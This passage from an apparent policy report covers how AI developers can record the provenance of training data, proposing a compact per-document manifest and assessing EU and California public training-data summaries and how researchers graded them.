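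A mission statement alone, such as "We collect text from all the world's cultures", would probably be too general to test. A collection policy is more useful because someone can compare it with the corpus. Suppose the fictional developer's policy had promised news and fiction from every country with more than 10 million English speakers. The school board investigating low marks for Nigerian English could then ask which Nigerian publications the developer had approached. The appraisal records might show that it had rejected three of them over the price, which the board couldn't learn by searching the finished corpus.

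### Origins have to be recorded on arrival

The advice to do too little at first depends on the accession record that archivists make when material arrives. It lists what the material is, how much there is, who gave it and where they have put it. Dundon, McPhee and colleagues call this step "a one-shot opportunity".

Dundon, Bennett and Larkin report that several departments at the University of California, Los Angeles, had collected papers under different procedures, which left a backlog of about 11,663 linear feet without proper accession records. In a 2018 survey of the backlog, staff had to enter many collection names as "unknown" or leave them blank. A project to repair the records began in 2021 and was estimated to end in 2036. Staff search old files for evidence of where each box came from. If they find none, they give the material a number starting with LSC-9999 to show that its provenance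 is unknown.

By September 2024 they had spent more than 3,500 hours on the project and completed the first phase for 1,869 feet of material, most of which researchers still could not find. The work had taken almost two hours per foot, about as much as the guidelines allow for describing a collection in average condition.

An archive can also lose material when the records about it are missing. At the Santa Cruz campus, an archivist spent about 280 hours on a similar backlog of 360 feet. She generally kept papers that had a signed gift agreement, but reassessed those without any paperwork and removed them if they did not fit the collecting policy. In all, the archive removed 173 feet. A developer that cannot show the terms on which it obtained a dataset may likewise have to delete it.

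Missing information about where material came from is harder to recover for a training corpus than for a room of boxes. Old papers often carry evidence of their origin, such as letterheads, signatures and postmarks, and a staff member may still remember the donor. Text extracted from a web page often has no such evidence. If the fictional developer saves the address, date and site terms of its forum posts as it collects them, it can put off describing the posts until somebody asks about them. Otherwise, its staff could spend 15 years on the posts and still not know where many of them came from.

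## Which records to keep while a training corpus is built

Several published formats can serve as a developer's version of an archive's accession record. Most describe whole datasets, but many of the questions in earlier sections are about a single document, so the developer will also need a manifest of individual documents.

### What the published formats describe

Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are questionnaires that a dataset's creators answer in prose. They cover what the dataset contains, how its creators collected it, and how others may use it. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) lists them among five well-known ways to describe datasets, and the EU's AI Act mentions them in its list of technical documents for high-risk systems. A datasheet is a good place to explain why the developer chose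 a source and what flaws the source has, but a program cannot reliably compare prose answers across thousands of datasets.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote provenance standards that suit automatic checks better. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 members, including Walmart, Pfizer and Mastercard, produced the first version, released in July 2024. The standards organisation OASIS then drafted a formal standard for tracking the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data, and invited public comments on it (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The drafting committee had only eight voting members in April 2026, according to OASIS (2026).

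Bills of materials come from software security, where companies list each program's components so that they can check which programs contain a newly discovered flaw. SPDX, a widely used format for these lists, now has a *Dataset* profile. It requires both a declared licence, which the publisher states, and a concluded licence, which the person compiling the record believes to apply. The two can differ. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A careful compiler would have entered "MIT" as the declared licence and "none" as the concluded one.

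The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on ten items that a bill of materials should include for each dataset, such as its origin, licence, sensitivity and hash. The list is voluntary. The fictional developer has 20 sources, so it would need only 200 entries. A hash of a dataset file would show that the file had changed, but not which of its millions of documents had changed.

W3C PROV, a web standard from 2013, is a vocabulary for describing provenance, which Moreau and Missier (2013) define as information about the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing something. For example, a cleaned web page could be an entity, and filtering could be the activity that produced it. PROV leaves users to choose which facts to record, so two developers could both follow it and publish records that couldn't be compared. The Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework notes that people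 usually have to adapt PROV to their own field, which makes it harder to use across fields.

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, applies PROV to machine learning data. Version 1.1, described in the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), can attach provenance to a dataset, a file, a field or a single value. In one of the specification's examples, every image label comes with the age and gender of the person who wrote it. A record like this would help the school board investigate the labellers' judgements if it also included their languages.

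Content credentials are signed records attached to an image, video or other media file. Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), they can state who or what made the file and how people edited it. Most web text has no credentials, and many websites strip them from uploaded images. A developer should copy any that survive into its own records before converting the file, because conversion can remove them too.

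| Format | Smallest unit it usually describes | Questions it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset | Why did the developer choose this source, and what are its known flaws? |
| Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS standards | Dataset | Where did data from another company come from, and what is it for? |
| SPDX profile and G7 list | Dataset or file | Which licence applies, and has anyone altered the file? |
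| W3C PROV | Whatever the user chooses | Which data and which processes produced this item? |
| Croissant 1.1 | Single value | Who or what labelled this example? |
| C2PA content credentials | Media file | Who or what made this picture? |

Croissant has the strongest evidence of adoption. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, and major repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle embed it. But repositories can generate this metadata from existing documentation, and it need not include provenance, so the figure is weak evidence that dataset creators have recorded where their data came from.

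Automatic generation can also produce valid files with little in them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill of materials had all the required fields, but only 39% listed any datasets. Almost all had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A law that required developers to publish a valid file in one of these formats would achieve very little unless it also specified what the file must contain.

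### A manifest entry of 100 bytes

The fictional developer can record the most important facts about each document in 100 bytes.

| Field | Bytes | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the text as collected | 32 | Recognising exact copies and later changes |
| Hash of the text after cleaning | 16 | Matching the entry to the text in the training files |
| Number of the web address in a separate list | 8 | Answering website owners, tracing planted documents |
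| Source, and number of the contract or synthetic batch | 5 | Paying licensors, tracing behaviour that came from another model |
| Time of collection | 4 | Ruling out test questions written later |
| Declared licence, concluded licence, and any opt-out in force | 5 | Checking whether the use was lawful |
| Language and variety | 2 | Finding text in a particular dialect |
| Filter scores, and which filter removed the document | 8 | Checking filters for bias and gaps |
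| Duplicate group, and number of copies found | 11 | Finding reposts of the same text |
| Position in the training files | 8 | Retrieving the text |
| Times used in training | 1 | Describing the mix |

For 10 billion documents, the entries take up 1 terabyte, about 4% of the 26 terabytes of text. They are this short because the developer uses codes, such as a number for each licence, and explains each code once in a separate list. Web addresses also need their own list, which adds 800 gigabytes before compression if the addresses average 80 characters.

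The manifest should also cover documents that the filters removed. The fictional developer in the section on bias collected 40 billion documents and kept 10 billion. Entries and addresses for all 40 billion would take up 7.2 terabytes and cost about $2,000 a year to store, at $23 per terabyte per month. This is a small amount of data for a model developer. According to *K2-Horizon*, the final weights of the largest model in that family take up 758 gigabytes, and the K2 Team released 68 checkpoints of it. If each checkpoint is as large as the final weights, the checkpoints take up more than 50 terabytes in total.

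The 2 million post-training examples should have longer entries that include the writer's code number and the version of the instructions the writer followed. Even at 1,000 bytes each, these entries would take up only 2 gigabytes.

The developer can combine a manifest with a published format by storing the manifest as a compact table and using one Croissant file to explain what the columns mean. The hashes also make it possible to prove that nobody has altered the manifest, as a later section explains.

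### Following one page through the pipeline

Suppose a bicycle repair shop's website has a page about adjusting brakes. A developer collects the page and processes it much as *MixtureVitae* describes.

1. Crawling. The crawler saves the page with its address and the time. The next program extracts the text and usually outputs nothing else, so this is where most pages lose their identity. To prevent this, the developer should give the page a number and create its manifest entry before extraction. Every later program then has to pass the number on with the text.

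2. Licence check. The developers of MixtureVitae accepted web pages from a list of government and international domains and from a list of sites with known permissive licences. They also accepted pages that contained a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no restrictive phrase such as "all rights reserved". The shop's page might pass because its footer offers the photographs under CC BY-SA, even though the shop never licensed the text. If the entry records that the page passed on a keyword, the developer can recheck all such pages later without reviewing the government sites.

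3. Cleaning. The MixtureVitae pipeline removes repeated headers and footers from some web text. On the shop's page, this could delete the footer, which is the only evidence for the licence. It would also change the hash, so the entry needs one hash from before cleaning and one from after.

4. Deduplication. A cycling forum has reposted the text, and the developer keeps the forum's copy. The shop's page should stay in the manifest with the same duplicate group number as the forum's. When the shop asks whether the developer used its page, a search for its address will then lead to the copy in the training data.

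5. Splitting. The K2 Team pretrained its models on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, so a longer document ends up in several pieces. The average document in the fictional developer's corpus has only about 650 tokens, so few pages need splitting. When one does, each piece should keep the page's number and have a piece number of its own.

6. Mixing. The MixtureVitae pipeline groups documents by website and packs several into one training example. The developer should record where each document starts and how many times the model trains on it. Without the starting positions, someone who finds an alarming passage in a training example might not be able to tell which page it came from.

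At each step, the program already has the information it needs to record, so the extra computing is negligible.

### What happens when people leave it until later

A developer with no manifest could search a public web archive for its documents. For the page about brakes, it would find copies from both the shop and the forum, and could not tell which one it had collected. It could learn what the shop's robots.txt file allowed on the day of the crawl only if somebody had archived that file.

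The best evidence on reconstruction concerns licences. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. It reported that more than 70% of licences on popular hosting sites were missing and that error rates were above 50%. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) that some of the licence labels gave users more freedom than the datasets' creators had intended.

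Later audits suggest the problem has persisted. *Don't Trust the Label* quotes a finding by Stalnaker and colleagues that 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences that 1,656 applications use, has a permissive licence. But of the 21 training datasets its developers list, nine have no licence and three require anyone who adapts them to share the result on the same terms.

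"Share-alike" terms of this kind reached the application in only 4.7% of the chains that began with them. Jewitt and colleagues call such losses "license laundering", but that term is too strong for some of them. Courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so a developer that drops the licence may not have broken any rule. The audit also covers only models whose developers declare their training datasets, which are 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

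Ten percent of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on an unlicensed dataset. Researchers could therefore help many developers by establishing the terms of a few hundred widely used datasets.

*Permissive-Washing* finds that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets it examines lack the full text of the licence. A developer should save a copy of the terms when it downloads a dataset, because a label such as "MIT" omits the copyright notice that the licence requires users to preserve. Jewitt and colleagues also tried to match 12,514 dataset names given by model developers to datasets on Hugging Face, and succeeded for only 10,193.

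### What fully open projects publish

Developers of fully open models already keep many of these records. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, built a toolkit called Dolma that stores each document with an identifier, a source and dates. Dolma keeps filter scores in separate files, so researchers can change a threshold without reprocessing the text. The French company Pleias publishes Common Corpus, in which each document has fields for its collection, licence, date, title, creator and language. These fields are close to a manifest, but they do not record what the filters removed.

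The developers of Apertus, the Swiss models, applied websites' current opt-outs to pages from older crawls. They could do this only because they had recorded which website each page came from, along with its text.

The K2-Horizon release includes 17 code repositories as well as the data. Most of its training datasets have an Apache 2.0 licence, and the collection based on web text has a CC BY 4.0 licence. These licences cover the team's own rights but do not show the terms under which each web page's author published it, so the manifest needs licence fields for every document.

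Builders publish much less about the effort involved. The K2 Team charts training time in days for all six models but leaves out data preparation. Wan and colleagues' transparency index provides indirect evidence. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and disclosed six things that no other company did, and Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' scores mostly reflect how much they prioritize transparency. IBM's score is good evidence that a commercial developer can document far more than most do, although the index measures what companies publish, not how complete their internal records are.

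### Staff time, lawsuits and requests for deletion

For the fictional developer, staff would cost much more than storage. If two engineers spent three months (about 900 hours in total) adding the manifest to the pipeline, their work would cost $90,000 at $100 an hour. They could reuse most of the code for the next corpus. Describing the 20 sources would cost another $48,000, according to the estimate in the section on archives. Small teams would struggle to afford this, so they should use existing tools such as Dolma where possible.

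Some developers may worry more about lawsuits. A manifest could show that a company crawled thousands of sites whose owners had opted out, and rights holders could demand it as evidence, so the company's lawyers might reasonably advise against creating one. But records can also protect a developer, for example by proving that it collected a page before the owner opted out. And under proposals such as the TRAIN Act, missing records would count against the developer. Companies with the most questionable sources have the most to lose from a manifest, so they are the least likely to follow voluntary standards.

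A developer that has to destroy pirated books, as Anthropic must under its settlement, can still keep the books' manifest entries, because the entries contain none of the text.

Personal data is more difficult because some rules favour deleting it and others favour keeping records. Under the GDPR, people have a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and organisations must not keep personal data longer than they need it. But providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and American courts can penalise a company that destroys relevant evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

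Suppose the dentist from an earlier section asks the developer to delete his forum post about his divorce. The developer can use the duplicate group number to find reposts. It then deletes the text and the web address, which may contain his name. This changes the hash of the file that contained the post, so the developer should record a new version of the file and the reason for the change. The deletion does not change models that have already trained on the post.

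If the developer erased every trace of the post, its next crawl could collect the post again. To prevent this, the developer can keep a keyed hash of the post's address and text, compute the same hash for each new page, and skip any that match. Computing the hash requires a secret key, so a stranger who obtained only the list of hashes could not test guesses against it. This method cannot recognise an edited repost. Regulators may still regard the keyed hash as personal data, because the developer can connect it to the post, so the developer should use it only to avoid collecting the post again.

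If a court has ordered the developer to preserve the post, the developer can't delete it yet. The GDPR makes an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims. The developer should remove the post from the data it uses for training and keep the one remaining copy in a sealed store that only its lawyers can open. It should also set a date to review whether the case still requires the copy, which could otherwise stay there for years after the case ends.

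## Telling an informative public summary from an uninformative one

Few outsiders see a developer's manifest, so most depend on the public summary. The EU and California both require one, and by early December 2026 researchers had found 80 summaries published under the European rule. Many have an entry in nearly every box of the official form, but a careful reader may still learn little about the data from them.

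### What the European template asks for

Every developer of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open models, must use the European Commission's form and cover all stages of training. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. The table lists the fields in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

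| Part | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name, the model version, any model it modified, and the release date; the types of content (text, images, audio, video) and a size range for each; the latest collection date; the languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For commercially licensed data, yes or no and the types of content; for other private data, the names if they are already public, and otherwise a general description |
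| 2.3 Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the collection period; the kinds of content and websites; a list of the largest domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
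| 2.6 Other data | A description, for example of scanned books or data labelled by people |
| 3. Processing | How it respected opt-outs from text and data mining; how it removed illegal content |

The size ranges are broad. The ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the largest corpus in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Developers do not have to give the proportions of their sources.

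A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. This rule is hard to apply to Common Crawl, which publishes its web pages in separate releases. The developers of Olmo 3 used 104 of them, so the average release was less than 1% of the total. The Commission forbids developers to split a dataset to avoid reporting it, but it gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of datasets, so a developer could argue that each release is a separate dataset too small to name.

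A developer has to rank the domains it crawls itself by how much content it took from each, then list the top 10% (for smaller companies, the top 5%, up to 1,000 domains). For a crawl of 4 million domains, about the number in FineWeb, a large developer would have to list 400,000 and a small one 1,000. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about whether the 10% applies to each type of content separately or to all content together. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, it is also unclear whether developers should measure size in bytes, tokens or something else. Video files are so large that ranking by bytes could push newspapers off the list.

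A bigger gap is that the list covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone else crawl. If the developer takes the same pages from Common Crawl, they count as a public dataset, and it does not have to list their domains. A newspaper could supply a large share of a model's news text without appearing anywhere in the summary.

The Commission asks for very little about licensed data because, it argues, rights holders already know about the licences they have signed. Publishers do, but a novelist may not know that her publisher has licensed her books. In an earlier draft, the AI Office (2025) asked for the total size of the licensed data and a list of other private datasets that made up more than 5% of their category. Open Future (2024) wanted developers to give the source of each licensed dataset and state whether the licence was exclusive.

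### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or by federal agencies for national defence, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve items a developer's "high-level summary" must include.

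1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which can be a general range.
4. The types of data points, such as the kinds of labels.
5. Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
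8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying individuals.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or otherwise changed the datasets, and why.
10. The period of collection, and whether collection is continuing.
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), one aim of the law is to let consumers compare competing systems. But six of the items (5 to 9 and 12) are mainly yes-or-no questions, and most large developers would probably answer yes to all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their data may contain personal information and aggregate consumer information. Goodwin notes that neither company names a specific dataset, although the first item asks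 for sources or owners. One of the few differences is that Anthropic states that it collects web pages with a general-purpose crawler, whereas OpenAI does not explain how it collects them. A consumer could not choose between the two on this basis. (xAI is challenging the law in court, as the next section explains.)

### Would the statement change if the data changed?

A simple test of a statement about training data is whether it would be different if the data were different. Information theory can quantify this. A statement that a share p of developers could truthfully make carries −log₂ p bits of information, where one bit is what someone learns from seeing how a fair coin landed.

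| Statement | Share of developers that could truthfully make it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "We use publicly available data" | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| "We trained on our users' conversations" | 50% | 1 bit |
| "We scanned printed books" | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| "Our web text comes from this one Common Crawl release" | 1 in 104 | 6.7 bits |

The first three shares are guesses, and the last assumes that a reader considers all 104 releases equally likely. The exact figures matter less than the differences between them. If 95% of developers could answer yes to each of California's six yes-or-no questions, and the answers were independent, six yeses would give a reader 0.44 bits of information in total.

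The European form has similar questions. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the summaries for 11 models and found that every developer reported using public datasets. The top size range for text included both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The question about user data was more informative, because OpenAI and Meta answered yes and the developers of Apertus, Bielik (a Polish model) and SmolLM3 answered no. The size ranges also sometimes separate models. xAI ticks the middle range for text in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) and the top range in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

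The number of bits in a summary does not measure how useful the information is. A hash of the whole corpus could carry 256 bits, yet a novelist would learn nothing from it about her book. A reader should also ask whether a different answer would change anyone's decision.

Statements that carry almost no information can still have legal value. Nearly every developer would claim to remove child sexual abuse material, so the claim hardly distinguishes one corpus from another. But if a developer states plainly that it removed this material when it didn't, a regulator can act on the false statement. The regulator can't do so if the statement doesn't commit the developer to having done anything.

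### Recurring faults

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found similar faults in many of the summaries it examined in August 2026. The examples below come from the companies' own documents unless noted.

Most developers report using well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI states that the data for GPT-6 Astra "includes text from Common Crawl", which would be true whether it used a thousand pages or every page ever released. It also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none. The Commission requires developers to name datasets above the 3% threshold, so OpenAI either used at least 34 datasets of each type or left out required names. Google's *Public Summary of Training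 Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names no public datasets at all.

The Lab found no developer that had named the websites it crawled. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists several kinds of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, along with "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". OpenAI and Google also list kinds of site. All three companies could replace most of the sites they crawled with others of the same kinds without having to change these descriptions.

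The Commission asks for the latest date on which a developer collected data. Anthropic answers that it collected "some data" up to July 2026, and OpenAI that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026. Read literally, neither answer rules out later data. Google gives a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 instead of the requested crawling period, and adds that it may update its models later. The hospital could not safely use any of these dates to rule out that the training data contained test questions. OpenAI's crawling period, from about March 2013 to May 2026, is more informative because it starts more than two years before the company existed, so someone else presumably collected the oldest pages.

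OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, which would be true even if it had used neither. Google writes that its process "may also involve" filtering out harmful content, including material that violates laws on child sexual abuse. Google's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* was slightly more definite, stating that the process involves such filtering "on a case-by-case basis". According to the Lab, xAI's summary for Grok does not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

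Some developers use one document for a whole family of models. Google's document names eight, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Commission allows models to share a summary only if its content would be identical for each. For a model based on an earlier one, the developer can describe just the additional data, but must do so in a separate summary. OpenAI extends its GPT-6 Astra summary to all later releases, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) contains almost the same sentence. The Lab found that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and that these often show important differences.

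Some developers avoid answering the question. The form has only yes and no boxes for whether a developer has signed licences with rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other (see below)", and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content. Blankvoort and colleagues found that when Microsoft had to state whether it had used public data to train Phi-4, it answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

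The same documents also contain informative answers. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated its synthetic data, while Anthropic gives only types of model, such as "large language models". But Anthropic discloses that part of its corpus comes from "acquired physical texts" and that it used no audio or video. xAI, now called SpacexAI, updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) on the day it released a new version, and identified the model as "Grok 4.6 (fine-tuning of Grok 4.5)". Its answers for Grok 4.5 itself rule out very little. According to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, the company ticked the top size range for every type of content and reported using all six categories of source.

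Developers could correct most of these faults in a sentence or two. Suppose the fictional developer took its web text from Common Crawl and had described it in OpenAI's words. It could write this instead:

> We used every Common Crawl release from January 2019 to March 2026 and kept only pages in English, Spanish and French. We added no web text after that.

A newspaper could now look up its articles in those releases. If it found none, it could rule out this source. If it found some, it would still not learn which of them had passed the filters. The hospital could rule out the web text as a source of any question written after March 2026. A school board in Portugal would know that the developer had discarded Portuguese pages. The two sentences contain only information the Commission already asks for and do not reveal the proportions of the mix.

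### How researchers have graded the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues developed the Lab's grading method.

1. An evaluator answers up to 242 small questions about the document, such as whether the developer gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each answer scores 1, 0.5 or 0.
2. The evaluator multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the question's importance. Optional fields count as if they were mandatory, which rewards developers that fill them in. Questions that do not apply drop out.
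3. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.
4. A second evaluator checks the result. The researchers then average the scores and convert them to grades from A+ to F.

In January 2026, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only five documents to grade, one of which (for Phi-4) did not claim to be a summary under the AI Act. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions in their model cards. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its power to impose fines. By early December, it had found 80 and graded 64.

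| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The deadline seems to have led developers to publish summaries, but with little detail. Only 11 of the 64 graded summaries received a B+ or better for usefulness, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

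The Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. It calls this analysis preliminary, and the number depends on how it treats summaries that cover several models. For example, the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Google names that model in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

The grades are good evidence of the gap between the best and worst summaries, but weaker evidence of small differences. For SmolLM3, the usefulness scores of the individual sections average 70%, whereas Blankvoort and colleagues give an overall score of 86%. Good presentation also raises a summary's grade. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), the general information section scores only 47.5% for clarity but 100% for consistency. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro received a higher usefulness grade than OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, although only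 OpenAI's names a public dataset.

A developer's choice of data also affects its grade. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, which the Commission asks developers to say very little about, and received an A for usefulness in the first assessment. Developers that use only open datasets can name all of them without exposing a trade secret. They deserve credit for this, but their high grades do not prove that a company with thousands of private contracts could disclose as much as easily. The evaluators also had no access to the training data, so a complete and well-written summary could receive an A even if it were false.

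The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues compile, covers much more than legally required summaries do. Of its 100 indicators in 2025, 20 concerned training data: 12 on how companies acquired it, three on how they processed it and five on its properties. For each method of acquisition, a company has to name its top five sources. For licensed data, this is stricter than the European form, which doesn't require a company to name any sources.

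None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The average score fell between 2024 and 2025, but part of the fall may be due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies, rather than to the industry becoming more secretive. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

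### What a well-completed summary could answer

The next table assumes that a developer has filled in every field honestly and precisely.

| Part of the form | Test questions | Dangerous material and planted behaviour | Bias | Rights holders and private individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Rules out questions written after the latest collection date | Almost nothing | Languages, but usually not dialects | Whether the data includes their kind of work |
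| Public datasets | Lets outsiders search the datasets for questions | Lets outsiders search them for hazardous or planted text | Lets outsiders sample them | Lets owners look for their works |
| Private datasets | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Languages, for some datasets | Whether the developer has signed any licences |
| Crawled data | Rules out questions written after the crawl | Shows whether a large site known for planted text was a source | Can reveal that few sites from a country were included | Identifies large sites, but few small ones |
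| User data | Whether leaks through users' conversations are possible | Whether users could have planted text | Whose habits the data may reflect | Tells users to check their privacy settings |
| Synthetic data | Names models that may have passed on test questions | Names models that may have passed on a behaviour | Names models that may have passed on a bias | Whether the developer copied another company's model |
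| Processing | Nothing | Only how the developer removed illegal content | Almost nothing | Whether the developer respected opt-outs |

The list of public datasets is the most valuable part of a public summary, because anyone can download a named dataset and search it for specific documents. The developer may have filtered the dataset further, so a match shows only that the document was available to the developer. Outsiders can't search private and licensed data this way.

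Even a perfect summary would leave important questions unanswered for every purpose. The hospital could not find out whether a particular question is in the private data, or whether the synthetic data contains a reworded version of it. The government safety institute would learn nothing about filters for dangerous knowledge, because the last part of the form covers only illegal content, and much dangerous knowledge is in lawful scientific papers. The school board would not learn what share of the data is in Nigerian English, how much of it the filters removed, or what instructions the labellers followed.

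A collecting society could not use the summary to divide a licence fee, because the developer doesn't have to give the proportions of fiction, news and other text. A summary also would not include files that a developer acquired but never trained on. Anthropic says this was true of the pirated books in the *Bartz* case.

### The case for asking so little

The European Commission did not design the form to answer such detailed questions. It calls the form a "common minimal baseline" and considers that listing individual works would go beyond the AI Act, which requires only a summary. According to its *General FAQ*, the summary should help rights holders assess how far a developer has met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. The Commission has ruled out checking whether a developer used particular works.

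Trade secrets were the other main reason. The Commission asks for less detail about private data than about public data and does not require developers to disclose the exact mix. Goodwin calls data selection and processing the "secret sauce" of a proprietary model, and reports that developers worry competitors could use detailed disclosures to copy their training strategies. This is a good argument for keeping the mix confidential, since developers spend a lot of money on experiments to find one that works.

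Trade secrecy is a poor justification for most of the faults in current summaries. Anyone can download Common Crawl, so a competitor would gain little from knowing which releases a developer used. The domain list is more sensitive, because it shows which sites a developer considered worth crawling and could help the sites' owners sue. But the Commission considered trade secrets when it decided to require the list, and it limited the list to a tenth of the domains and did not ask how much text came from each. A developer that gives only ".com, .org, and .net" is therefore withholding information that the Commission decided should be public.

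The Commission can revise the form as it gains experience. It could require developers to name each Common Crawl release they used and to extend the domain list to pages taken from Common Crawl. It could also tell them to write "we did" or "we did not" instead of "we may". A developer with a manifest like the one in the previous section could produce the longer domain list by counting the documents from each domain, which would take a computer a few hours at most.

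## Who should see the records, and how to check that they are true

A developer cannot safely publish its whole manifest, because some entries would help people find dangerous text or plant it. But outsiders cannot check the public summary unless some of them see the detailed records. Regulators, auditors, courts and users of a search service can each see part of the records without the developer publishing them.

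### Access without publication

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply, can use its *Model Documentation Form*. On the form, developers give the size of the training data to two significant figures, whereas the public summary gives only a broad range. They also describe the data's subjects, regions and languages, how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, and what they did about unsuitable sources and bias. The recommended lengths of these descriptions add up to 1,400 words. The form has no field for a list of works or domains.

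The AI Office sees the form only if it asks, and it may request only the items it strictly needs. Companies that build on a model automatically receive a few of the answers, but not those about languages or bias. A company that adapts the fictional developer's model to mark essays would learn how the developer cleaned the text, but would have no right under the form to the information that matters most to the school board.

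An auditor can read the training text itself in a secure room, on computers with no internet connection, and take away only totals and notes. This exposes the most sensitive material, including the documents that a safety filter removed, but only to a few people who have signed confidentiality agreements. The auditor must choose the sample, because a developer could choose one that leaves out whatever it wants to hide.

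A court can order an inspection even if the developer objects, but the claimant's case first has to reach that stage. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the EU's highest court on the publisher Like Company's case against Google. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and partly for this reason considered the questions about training inadmissible. The court does not have to follow his advice, but if it does, publishers will need evidence that a developer used their work before they can get an answer on whether the use was lawful.

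Inspectors can also search badly. Shen and colleagues warn that someone without technical training might look only for identical strings, and so miss paraphrases and translations.
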